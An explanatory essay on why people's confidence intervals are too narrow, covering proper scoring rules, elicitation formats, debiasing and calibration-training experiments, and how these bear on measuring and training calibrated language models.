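# Why confidence intervals are too narrow, why correction mostly fails, and what this means for training calibrated AI models

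## What a confidence interval promises and how it is scored

Psychologists and forecasters use the term "confidence interval" for a range given with the probability that it contains an unknown number. For example, someone who does not know the length of the Nile might say there is a 90% chance that it is between 5,000 and 8,000 kilometres. The 90% is the interval's stated level. Statisticians also use the term for a range computed from a sample by a fixed procedure, but the intervals discussed here are judgments, which some researchers call credible intervals or uncertainty intervals.

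If a person gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the truth. In experiments, about half do. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the usual range of results at 30% to 60%. In their own experiment, they asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry. They told the students that about four of the 40 intervals should miss. The intervals contained the truth 41% of the time when the answer was a percentage and 39% when it was a quantity, so about 24 of a typical participant's 40 intervals missed.

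Language models make the same kind of error when asked for ranges. Unlike people, they can train against a numerical score for many thousands of rounds, and what they learn depends on what that score measures.

### Three errors that share a name

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for several different errors, which Moore and Healy (2008) sorted into three types in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking one has done better than one has, as when a student believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. Suppose that 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five. These students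 were too pessimistic about their scores and also too certain. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

Much of the older evidence mixes two of these errors. In a well-known kind of experiment, people answer a question such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then give the probability that their answer is right. If their probabilities tend to be too high, they have both overestimated their performance and been too sure of what they know, and no analysis of the answers can separate the two errors. Questions about numbers avoid this problem because a guess can be too high or too low however wide the range around it is.

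The distinction matters because overestimation and overplacement reverse with task difficulty, while overprecision does not. On hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people reason badly. Suppose a student expected to score five, but she and everyone else scored two. Her impression of her own performance is imperfect, so a sensible estimate lies between five and two, perhaps at three. She knows even less about how the others did, so her estimate for them stays closer to five, perhaps at four. She has overestimated her own score and ranked herself too low. Some ways of asking the question produce less overprecision than others, but in the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, none made people's intervals too wide.

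### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The coverage of a set of intervals is the share that contain the true value. For N questions with true values xᵢ and intervals from lᵢ to uᵢ:

coverage = (number of questions with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / N

Intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches their stated level. Similarly, a forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Coverage below the stated level is the usual sign of overprecision, but a few questions provide little evidence about one person. If someone perfectly calibrated at the 90% level answers ten questions, there is about a 7% chance that seven or fewer of her intervals will contain the true answer.

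Coverage is a poor target because a forecaster can reach it without knowing anything. Suppose a contest rewards coverage as close as possible to 90% on ten questions. A contestant could answer nine of them with a range from minus infinity to plus infinity, and the tenth with an obviously wrong range, such as one to two metres for the height of Mount Everest. Nine of the ten ranges would contain the truth, so coverage would be exactly 90%, even though the answers are worthless.

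Those answers lack sharpness, which is the narrowness of intervals or, for a whole probability distribution, its concentration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and shows by simulation why calibration alone is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast exactly the second distribution. Another ignored μ and always forecast a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, much as someone might forecast tomorrow's weather from long-run averages. Both are calibrated, but the ideal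 forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide and the other's are 4.7 units wide. A third forecaster chose at random among three wrong distributions on each occasion, and the errors offset one another so closely that a standard calibration check barely detected them.

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate why sharpness matters with a house that sells for $500,000. Estimates of $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000 both contain the price, but only the narrow one helps a buyer decide on a bid. In their experiment, coverage on the percentage questions was 44% in participants' own field and 41% outside it, a difference too small to be reliable. But the experts' ranges were narrower, and their midpoints were closer to the truth. The better midpoints raised coverage and the narrower ranges lowered it by roughly the same amount.

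### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a single number that can reflect both calibration and sharpness. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) presents the same rules as rewards, with the opposite sign.

A scoring rule S is proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution G cannot expect to do better by reporting some other distribution F:

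E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y), where the outcome Y follows G

The rule is strictly proper if reporting G is the only way to get the best expected score. Under such a rule a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. The linear score, for example, equals the forecast's probability density at the true value, so it rewards forecasters for putting probability where the truth turned out to be. But the best strategy under this rule is to put nearly all the probability on the most likely value, however unsure the forecaster is.

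Gneiting and Raftery measured the consequences on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs differed too little from each other. The typical error of their average was 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery then looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best average score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 for four proper scores, which means widening the forecasts, but 0.05 for the linear score. Tuning on the linear score would have shrunk the forecasts to a twentieth of their width, even though they were already too narrow.

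### The Brier score, the interval score and the CRPS

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, applies to events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A little algebra shows that the rule is strictly proper. If the forecaster believes that the chance is q and states p, her expected score is

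q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she states, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. (Gneiting and Raftery add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which only doubles the score.) The Brier score suits the task of judging how likely a fixed range is to contain the truth.

For the task of producing the range, the usual choice is the interval score, also known as the Winkler score after the statistician Robert Winkler. Let l and u be the ends of the range, x the true value, and α the chance of a miss that the stated level allows, so that α is 0.10 at the 90% level. The score is the width of the range plus a penalty for each unit by which the truth falls outside it:

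interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the nearer end of the range, if x lies outside it)

A range from 10 to 20 at the 90% level has a width of 10, and each unit by which it misses the truth adds 2/0.10 = 20 points. If the truth is 15, the score is 10. If the truth is 23, the score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. A more cautious range from 5 to 25 scores 20 in both cases, which is 10 points worse when the truth is 15 and 50 points better when it is 23. The penalty for a miss rises with the stated level, so the same three-unit miss adds 12 points at the 50% level, 60 at the 90% level and 600 at the 99% level. At the 90% level, a forecaster does best on average by giving the values that she thinks the truth has a 5% and a 95% chance of falling below. The contestant with nine limitless ranges gets an infinitely bad score because the width of those ranges is infinite.

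The interval score also detects a subtler fault that checking coverage and average width would miss. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, then compared three methods of making 95% intervals for that value, using 100,000 intervals per method.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
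| Same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Ranges chosen for the smallest average width at 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The ranges with the smallest average width look best on the first two measures because they shrink to a single point just when the next value is hardest to predict. This also gives them a worse interval score than the true distribution.

The interval score is in the units of the question, so in an average over many questions, a range for the population of China would count far more than a range for someone's age. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, test language models on questions whose answers are all powers of ten, so a width of 2 in the exponent always means a factor of 100.

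The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a whole distribution over a number. Let F(y) be the probability that the forecaster gives to the truth being y or less. For any threshold y this is a forecast of a yes-or-no event, with a Brier score of its own, and the CRPS adds up those Brier scores over all thresholds:

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here 1{y ≥ x} is 1 when y is at least as large as the truth x and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

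CRPS(F, x) = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance of the draws from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. Suppose that a forecaster gives equal chances to 10 and 20, and the truth is 23. The draws are on average 8 units from the truth and 5 units from each other, so the CRPS is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. A forecaster who had named 15 with complete certainty would have scored 8, because for a single-number forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error. The second form needs only a set of draws, which makes it convenient for language models.

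### How a language model expresses uncertainty about a number

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The simplest way to get an interval from a model is to ask it to state one. A researcher can also build an interval from the token probabilities. Epstein and colleagues asked for whole-number answers, took the probabilities of the first token, and collected the most probable integers until their total probability passed the stated confidence level. A third method is to ask the model the same question many times and take the 5% and 95% quantiles of its answers. These methods can give quite different results. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 90% intervals contained the truth 63% of the time when the model stated them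 and 85% of the time when Epstein and colleagues built them from token probabilities.

Token probabilities are hard to use for longer numbers. A number usually takes up several tokens, so finding a model's distribution over the whole number normally requires repeated sampling, which is slow, as Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They trained small networks to predict the quantiles of those samples from the model's internal activations, before it had written a digit. The predicted spread closely tracked the spread of the actual samples. Such a network recovers the model's own distribution of answers, which may still be far too narrow compared with the truth.

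Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and software rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from "verifiable" rewards, which developers use where factual correctness matters, as in mathematics and programming.

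Later stages of training can undo some of the calibration that a model had after pretraining. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that tuning a model to human preferences may make its token probabilities less well calibrated, and notes that asking such a model for a probability in words can work better. But developers can also train a model for calibration directly by minimising the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if its answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). For numerical answers, they can use the interval score or the CRPS.

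## Experiments that change how people are asked

The quality of people's intervals, like that of GPT-4o mini's, depends on how researchers ask for them. Someone with a settled opinion about when an event happened should give the same 80% interval whether she names both ends at once, names each end separately, or judges a series of proposed ranges. In experiments the answers differ a good deal, and the ordinary request for a range produces some of the worst coverage. A better format may correct what people believe, or it may change only the range they report. If it changes only the reported range, the improvement should disappear when researchers ask the ordinary question again.

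### Separate questions for the two bounds

Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for 80% intervals in two ways. In the range format, people gave the start and end of a period they were 80% sure contained the date of an event. In the two-point format, they gave one date they were 90% sure the event came after and another they were 90% sure it came before. This leaves a 10% chance at each end, so the two dates also form an 80% interval. According to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, the intervals contained the truth 39% of the time in the range format and 57% in the two-point format, which closed a little under half of the gap to 80%.

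Soll and Klayman suggested that two questions make people search their memory twice, which brings up more varied evidence. They also examined whether people miss the truth because they set their widths inconsistently. Making some ranges much too wide and others much too narrow increases misses overall, because the narrow ranges miss the truth much more often, while the wide ones would probably have contained it anyway. Inconsistency contributed to the error, but the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow overall, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

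Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, separated the bounds more completely by asking some participants for only a lower bound and others for only an upper bound. Combining the two groups' bounds gave a wider interval than when the same person gave both. Ranges also widened when the question asked for improbably low and improbably high values.

If people simply retrieve too little evidence, telling them to look for more should help. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes an experiment in which participants gave an estimate and a 90% range, then tried again. Strategies for the second attempt included considering why the first answer might be wrong and breaking the problem into smaller estimates. The groups' average coverage was 29.6% to 33.5% on the first attempt and 30.5% to 34.8% on the second.

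Even the confidence level people are asked for has little effect on how wide their intervals are. If a person's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, her 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as her 50% interval. Teigen and Jørgensen varied the requested confidence widely, in numbers and in words, and found that width stayed much the same. The same range is badly overconfident if the request was for 90%, but much less so if it was for 50%. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. An interval given at a single confidence level is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain someone is.

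### Judging a range instead of producing one

In the experiments described so far, people were given a confidence level and had to choose a range to match it, a task known as interval production. In interval evaluation, people are given the range and estimate the probability that it contains the truth. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found less overconfidence in evaluation than in production, a pattern psychologists call format dependence. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) found a similar contrast between interval production and two-choice questions like the one about absinthe, on which overconfidence was slight. Uriel Haran's dissertation on reducing the error cites the same study for the usual finding that 90% intervals contain the truth about half the time.

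Two-choice questions and intervals differ in more than format, so the fairest comparison uses the same ranges for both tasks. Winman, Hansson and Juslin did this in two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), and overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged the probability that the intervals contained the quantity. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003), the same researchers had linked the difference to naive sampling, which means treating the spread of a few remembered cases as the spread of the whole population.

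Winman and his co-authors also built a procedure that finds an interval at any desired confidence level by asking people to evaluate ranges. Suppose a researcher wants a 90% interval for the population of Spain. The procedure starts with a range around some value, which may be the person's own guess, someone else's guess or a random number. If the person gives the range a 70% chance of containing the answer, she sees a wider one next, and if she gives it 97%, she sees a narrower one. This continues until she gives a range a 90% chance. The final intervals were less overprecise than the ones people produced directly.

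People even doubt ranges they have just produced. Teigen and Jørgensen asked participants how likely their own 90% intervals were to contain the answer, and the estimates could be 50% or lower. In another study that Mandelkern describes, people estimated that about six in ten of their own 90% intervals were correct. He concludes that they do not understand what a request for a 90% interval means, and give a range they are about 60% confident in.

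On this reading, the shortfall in coverage has two parts. Suppose someone expects 60% of her 90% intervals to contain the truth, and 40% of them do. Then 30 points of the shortfall come from reporting ranges that do not match her belief, and 20 from overestimating how often those ranges contain the truth. Teigen and Jørgensen's results show both parts, since coverage was lower even than the participants' reduced confidence. However, the second question may do more than reveal an existing belief, because seeing a finished range and having to put a number on it could prompt doubts that the person did not have when choosing the bounds.

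### Letting people choose their own level

Protocols for consulting experts combine several of these ideas. In the four-step method, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate, and finally the probability that the range contains the truth, so she chooses both the width of the range and its confidence level. The bounds come first because designers worry that people who start with a best estimate will stay too close to it.

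Mandel and colleagues tested whether that order matters in three experiments with a total of 550 participants. Each participant estimated 18 percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Two-thirds of the questions were about other participants, such as how many had petted a cat in the last three days, so that people couldn't look everything up. One group gave the best estimate before the range, and the other gave it afterwards.

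Participants chose ranges about 40 percentage points wide, and their confidence in them averaged about 74%. To compare people with different confidence levels, Mandel and colleagues rescaled every range to 80% by moving its bounds in proportion. For example, if someone was 60% confident in a range from 30 to 60, with a best estimate of 40, the rescaled range ran from about 27 to 67. In the three experiments, the rescaled ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time. The rescaling accounts for little of the shortfall from 80%, because going from 74% to 80% widens a range by 8% under this formula, compared with the 14% a normal distribution would require.

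Whether people gave the bounds or the best estimate first made no reliable difference to width, confidence or coverage. Soll and Klayman had also found that the position of the best estimate did not matter, but Block and Harper, in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), had found better calibration when people wrote down a best estimate first. Giving the bounds first may slightly improve the best estimate. Its average error was about 20 points when the bounds came first and 22 when the best estimate did, but only one of nine comparisons was statistically reliable.

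### Assigning a probability to every possible value

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all the possible values into bins and asked people for the probability that each bin contained the answer, instead of asking for bounds. The probabilities had to add up to 100%, and a program calculated a 90% interval from them.

Suppose someone forecasting a temperature gives 5% to 40–49°F, 20% to 50–59°F, 40% to 60–69°F, 25% to 70–79°F and 10% to 80–89°F. The program starts with the most probable bin, 60–69°F, and adds neighbouring bins as long as the total stays within 90%. The bins on either side bring the total to 85%. The more probable of the next two neighbours, 80–89°F, has 10%, but only 5 points are missing, so the program adds half of that bin. The resulting interval runs from 50°F to about 85°F.

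Haran and colleagues expected this to help because people cannot overlook extreme values when every value is on the screen. In all three of their experiments, the calculated intervals had much better coverage than ordinary 90% intervals:

| Participants | Quantity | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage of intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
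| 116 | Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 | Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The improvement came from wider intervals, since the midpoints were no closer to the truth. In the Pittsburgh experiment, the average width was 32°F with bins and 24°F without. Participants also answered in a two-point format, giving separate values for the 5% and 95% points. Those intervals averaged 33°F, but a few very wide ones inflated the average, and coverage was still only 74%.

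The two temperature experiments provide weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. All the Pittsburgh participants were forecasting nearly the same event, so an unusual week could have put the truth outside most people's intervals. The actual temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F. In the Washington experiment, only 24 people gave ordinary intervals, and seven of those intervals contained the truth.

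The experiment on presidents avoids this problem because each participant answered 16 questions with answers spread over the century. Intervals from bins were 36 years wide on average, against 18 for ordinary intervals. The interval score from the previous section suggests that the extra width was worthwhile. At the 90% level, the score adds one point for each year of width and 20 points for each year by which an interval misses the answer. The 18 extra years of width are therefore offset if the average miss, counted over all questions, shrinks by 0.9 years. Intervals from bins missed 23 fewer times in every hundred, which would be enough if the misses they avoided had averaged four years. Even so, they contained the answer only 77% of the time, well short of 90%.

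The size of the bins also affected the answers. Haran and colleagues gave some of the Washington participants ten main bins and others twenty, each half as wide. People with twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, and people with ten bins to 4.2. If the answers had depended only on people's beliefs, the first number would have been about twice the second. Finer bins therefore produced narrower intervals, so at least part of the width came from the layout of the form.

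### Whether people become less confident

Ordinary intervals and intervals calculated from bins answer different questions, so it is hard to tell whether the bins reduce anyone's confidence. A participant may feel obliged to put some probability in every bin, even those she considers impossible. Her calculated interval would then widen without any change in her belief. Hu and Simmons avoided this problem in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023) by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way.

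In one of their ten studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then assigned probabilities to eight bins, some gave a 90% interval, and a control group did neither. Everyone then estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the actual score. The average estimate was 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. Participants who had used the bins gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher than the control group. They were also somewhat more willing to bet a 20-cent bonus on their predictions, although that difference could be due to chance.

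Nine of the studies included a control group. In eight of them, people who filled in bins were more confident than the control group, by between 1.7 and 5.4 points, and the ninth found no effect. Some of these differences were too small to be reliable on their own. Hu and Simmons had expected the bins to lower confidence. It made no difference whether people gave their best guess before or after filling in the bins. Participants were overconfident in every condition of every study, so any rise in confidence made the error worse.

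Hu and Simmons also confirmed, in most of the studies where they checked, that intervals calculated from bins are wider than ordinary ones. This can happen even if people become more certain of their predictions. A person who puts 70% on the bins nearest to her prediction and scatters the other 30% thinly over the rest will have a wide calculated 90% interval. There is also some evidence that people put probability on outcomes they consider impossible. In two studies of basketball forecasts, Hu and Simmons had one group mark every range of scores that might be correct before filling in the bins. More than 60% of that group gave some probability to ranges they had not marked.

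Hu and Simmons designed the basketball studies to find out why confidence rises. Marking the possible ranges had no reliable effect on confidence, but assigning probabilities increased it, even among people who had marked the ranges first. Most people assigned more than half of the probability to the three bins closest to their prediction, and Hu and Simmons think this persuades them that they were right. Another possibility is that a list of implausible alternatives makes the favourite look more likely. Asking for second-best and third-best guesses also tended to raise confidence.

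These results also show that interval evaluation does not always remove overconfidence. The football fans judged whether a score would fall within five points of their prediction, which is a form of interval evaluation, and were still overconfident by more than 20 percentage points. Their ranges were narrow and centred on their own best guesses, and such ranges may be harder to judge than ranges from another source.

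Interval width may also be a poor measure of confidence. Among the football fans, people who gave higher confidence ratings were more willing to bet on their predictions, with a correlation of 0.28. If width reflected uncertainty, people with wider intervals should have been less willing to bet, but the correlation between width and willingness to bet was only −0.05 for ordinary intervals and −0.11 for intervals from bins.

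Hu and Simmons's participants were online volunteers, not experts, and they predicted only sports results and other people's preferences. The rise in confidence was small and shrank over successive predictions. Some people became less confident, though, and when Hu and Simmons asked why, many of them said the bins had made them notice outcomes they had not considered, which is how Haran and colleagues expected the method to work.

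### When people return to the ordinary question

If a format changes how people think about their uncertainty, some of the benefit should remain when they go back to giving ordinary ranges. Haran and colleagues report that participants who switched from Winman, Hansson and Juslin's procedure back to another format gave intervals as narrow as before, so none of the benefit remained.

Haran and colleagues tested their own method for the same effect in the experiment on presidents. Half the participants gave ordinary 90% intervals for eight presidents and then used bins for the other eight, while the rest did the reverse. Ordinary intervals averaged 15.6 years among people who had not yet used the bins and 20.8 years among people who had. Practice alone does not explain the difference, because intervals did not widen over the course of either set of eight. But the increase of about 5 years is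 only about a quarter of what would be needed to match the 36-year intervals that the bins produced. The evidence for a lasting effect is also limited to width, and wider intervals do not necessarily have better coverage.

Hu and Simmons repeated this test with what they considered a cleaner design and did not find the effect, so a few rounds with bins probably don't teach people to give better ranges. Bins can still help someone who needs a range with good coverage and doesn't mind how the forecaster arrives at it, but that person would have to use them for every new question.

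## Experiments that train, pay or warn people

A more direct way to correct the error is to tell people about it, let them practise and show them their results. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard University tried this in the 1960s and described it in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, circulated in 1969 and published in 1982. They asked people for points on a probability distribution, such as the values that the truth had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. These two values form a 50% interval, which should contain the truth half the time. Twice as many true values fell outside these intervals as inside, so coverage was about 33%, as quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

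The error is more striking at higher confidence levels. 98% intervals should miss the true value 2% of the time, but in studies up to the late 1970s they typically missed it more than 25% of the time.

### Warning people, and widening their intervals for them

Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because the size of the error varied so much between questions and between people. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists Alpert and Raiffa's experiment among those that showed little evidence of better calibration after training. Telling people the target doesn't seem to be enough either, since McKenzie and colleagues' participants knew how many of their intervals should miss.

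One reason warnings mostly fail may be that the correction needed is so large. If someone's 98% intervals miss 30% of the time, she has to accept that outcomes she considered very unlikely are fairly probable. She also has to decide how far to move each bound, which she can't learn from a general warning.

A further difficulty, according to the post on Gelman's blog, is that people who know their ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened them. The post suggests that forecasters first write down a range that feels reasonable, without thinking about coverage, and then multiply its width by 1.5. The factor comes from the normal distribution, where a range that contains the truth 33% of the time extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the middle and one that contains it 50% of the time extends 0.67. By the same reasoning, 90% intervals that contain the truth half the time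 need to be about 2.4 times as wide.

The post tries the rule on how many yards the American football player Tom Brady threw in his career. The first range was 20,000 to 100,000. The rule, which stretches ranges by ratios when a quantity can't be negative, widened it to 13,000 to 150,000. The first range already contained the answer, 89,214, so the extra width gained nothing. A fixed factor can bring average coverage to the right level, but it widens the good ranges along with the bad ones. The variation that Alpert and Raiffa reported also suggests that no single factor will suit everyone.

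*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2022) compared this kind of widening with two methods that rely on further thought. In two experiments, participants gave several points on a probability distribution for the answer to each general knowledge question. They then considered hypothetical bets on their estimates, argued against their estimates, or gave the whole distribution again within a range that had been automatically stretched. Stretching the range and asking again reduced overprecision more than the bets or the arguments, which did little. Asking again left the final judgment to participants, who could still put most of the probability in the middle of the wider range.

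### Arguing and betting against one's own estimate

An earlier experiment shows in more detail why reconsidering an estimate achieves so little. In *Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) asked 110 students at the Polytechnic University of Turin ten questions. Five were about the environment, such as the UN climate panel's projection of sea-level rise over the next 100 years, and five were general knowledge, such as the area of Italy. The students first gave a lowest and a highest value that they were absolutely sure the true answer lay between. They then filled in the probability distribution between those limits.

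Next, some students had to say whether they could think of any explanation that would put the truth beyond either limit. If they could, they had to move that limit outwards. The others imagined a bet in which they would pay €100 if the truth lay beyond the limit and receive €1 if it did not. Accepting makes sense only if the chance of losing is below about 1%, so students who refused were contradicting their claim to be absolutely sure. They also had to move the limit outwards.

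Students widened only 262 of 824 distributions. Their 90% intervals missed about half the time, and neither method improved this overall. Looking for explanations led to more revisions than the bets did, but any difference in the number of misses was too small to be reliable. The actual miss rate was probably higher, because Ferretti and colleagues had discarded 107 answers whose whole range lay above three times the true value or below a third of it. Some may have been unit errors, but all were misses, and including them would raise the miss rate to about 56%.

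The experiment also compared two ways of filling in the distribution. Some students named values for set probabilities, and others gave probabilities for set values. The second method had worked well in two earlier studies but helped only slightly this time. Ferretti and colleagues think this is because the students were dividing up a range they had chosen themselves, which was too narrow from the start. They recommend that someone else supply the limits, as Haran, Moore and Morewedge did with their bins.

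Bets were more useful for correcting the middle of the distribution. A median is the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, so people should not mind which side they bet on. But students preferred one side of their own median in 180 of 433 cases. When they adjusted the median to remove the preference, it moved towards the truth 106 times and away from it 57 times. Their first answers had evidently left out some of what they believed, but moving the middle of a range does not widen it.

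### Feedback on similar questions

Feedback gives people new information, whereas bets and arguments make them go over what they already know. Kelly and Mandel distinguish outcome feedback, which gives people the correct answers, from performance feedback, which compares their results with what they should have achieved, for example by showing that their 90% intervals contained the truth only half the time. Performance feedback improved calibration in several of the studies they review, but not in Sharp and colleagues (1988) or Doussau and colleagues (2023). The results for outcome feedback are more mixed, and in one study it moved people from overconfidence to underconfidence.

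How much feedback helps seems to depend largely on whether the questions resemble each other. In Gideon Keren's 1987 study, experienced bridge players were very well calibrated when they judged their chances of making a contract, which means winning the number of tricks they have undertaken to win. They make the same kind of judgment in every hand and learn the result within minutes. Being corrected on the length of the Nile, by contrast, helps little in estimating Mozart's date of birth. When Keren later gave people feedback on unrelated general knowledge questions, their overconfidence did not change.

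Experiments with two-choice questions mostly support this explanation. Winman and Juslin (1993) asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden and how sure they were, and told some of them after each answer whether it was right. Those who got this feedback were no longer overconfident by the fourth of six rounds, and their overconfidence did not return when the feedback stopped. The others remained overconfident throughout. But Subbotin (1996) gave people feedback on 100 comparisons of the sizes of European capitals or countries, and it did not reduce their overconfidence when the comparisons were hard. People may need similar questions to learn from feedback, but they do not always learn even when the questions are similar.

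*The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004) tested how feedback affects the intervals people give. People saw time series (sequences of values, such as monthly sales figures) that differed in how much they fluctuated at random and in whether they had a trend. They were asked for a range that would contain future values with a given probability. After receiving feedback, they gave intervals for new series and could change the probability as well as the range.

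The participants' intervals were overconfident at first and improved significantly after feedback. Bolger and Önkal-Atay conclude that most of the improvement came from learning to judge how noisy each series was. Participants did not resort to enormous ranges with probabilities close to 100%, which would also have reduced their overconfidence. This is the most encouraging result for training, because people learned which ranges to widen, which they could not have learned from a warning or a fixed factor. The task was unusually favourable, though, because participants could see the evidence about uncertainty in the series, while someone estimating the population of Spain from memory has no series to inspect.

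Feedback about a subject may not have the same effect as feedback about intervals. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, taught people the incomes of 136 invented companies in five regions. One group went through the set twice (272 trials with feedback) and another four times (544 trials). Both groups then estimated each company's income and gave 50%, 80% and 100% intervals.

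The group with more training made significantly more correct estimates, but its intervals were no better calibrated, much as McKenzie and colleagues found with people answering in their own field. Both groups were overconfident. People gave intervals only after the training, so they could learn about incomes from the feedback but not how often their ranges missed. Hansson and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people base an interval on only a handful of remembered cases, however many they have seen. The experiment had only 13 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference in calibration. Hundreds of trials did not remove the overconfidence, but extra knowledge may still reduce it.

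### Calibration courses and new subjects

Organisations that buy calibration training want it to improve judgments about matters the course didn't cover. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision-makers, compares calibration to physical fitness and says it can be trained through habit, feedback and repetition. Its examples of success include bridge players and weather forecasters, who face a steady stream of similar questions and get prompt answers, whereas most people who take a short course return to jobs that don't offer this.

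Kelly and Mandel tested such a course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course, from Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with both kinds of feedback. It teaches people to start with extremely wide ranges, to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to compare their confidence with a bet. The analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with her stated probability. If she prefers the wheel, she is less confident than she said.

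The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually within five days. Each test had 20 questions that asked for a 90% interval for a city's population and 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities. The analysts also gave their confidence in each true-or-false answer. The practice questions in the course covered general knowledge, so the tests measured whether the training carried over to a new subject.

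Kelly and Mandel report averages that imply interval coverage rose from somewhere between 36% and 48% before the course to somewhere between 64% and 76% after it. The improvement was large, but coverage was still well short of 90%. Results varied widely between analysts. After the course, 20 of the 70 had either every interval right or every interval wrong.

On the true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it. They got 80% right the first time and 76% the second, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points. Analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely than others to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general, without making them better at telling how much they knew. The course would have looked very effective if they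 had given only the interval questions, and harmful if they had given only the true-or-false ones.

This may be because the course discusses overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and most of its techniques encourage doubt. A general loss of confidence may help someone who mainly gives intervals, because she nearly always errs toward overconfidence. However, the experiment had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of taking the test twice. It also does not show whether the improvement lasted beyond the first few days.

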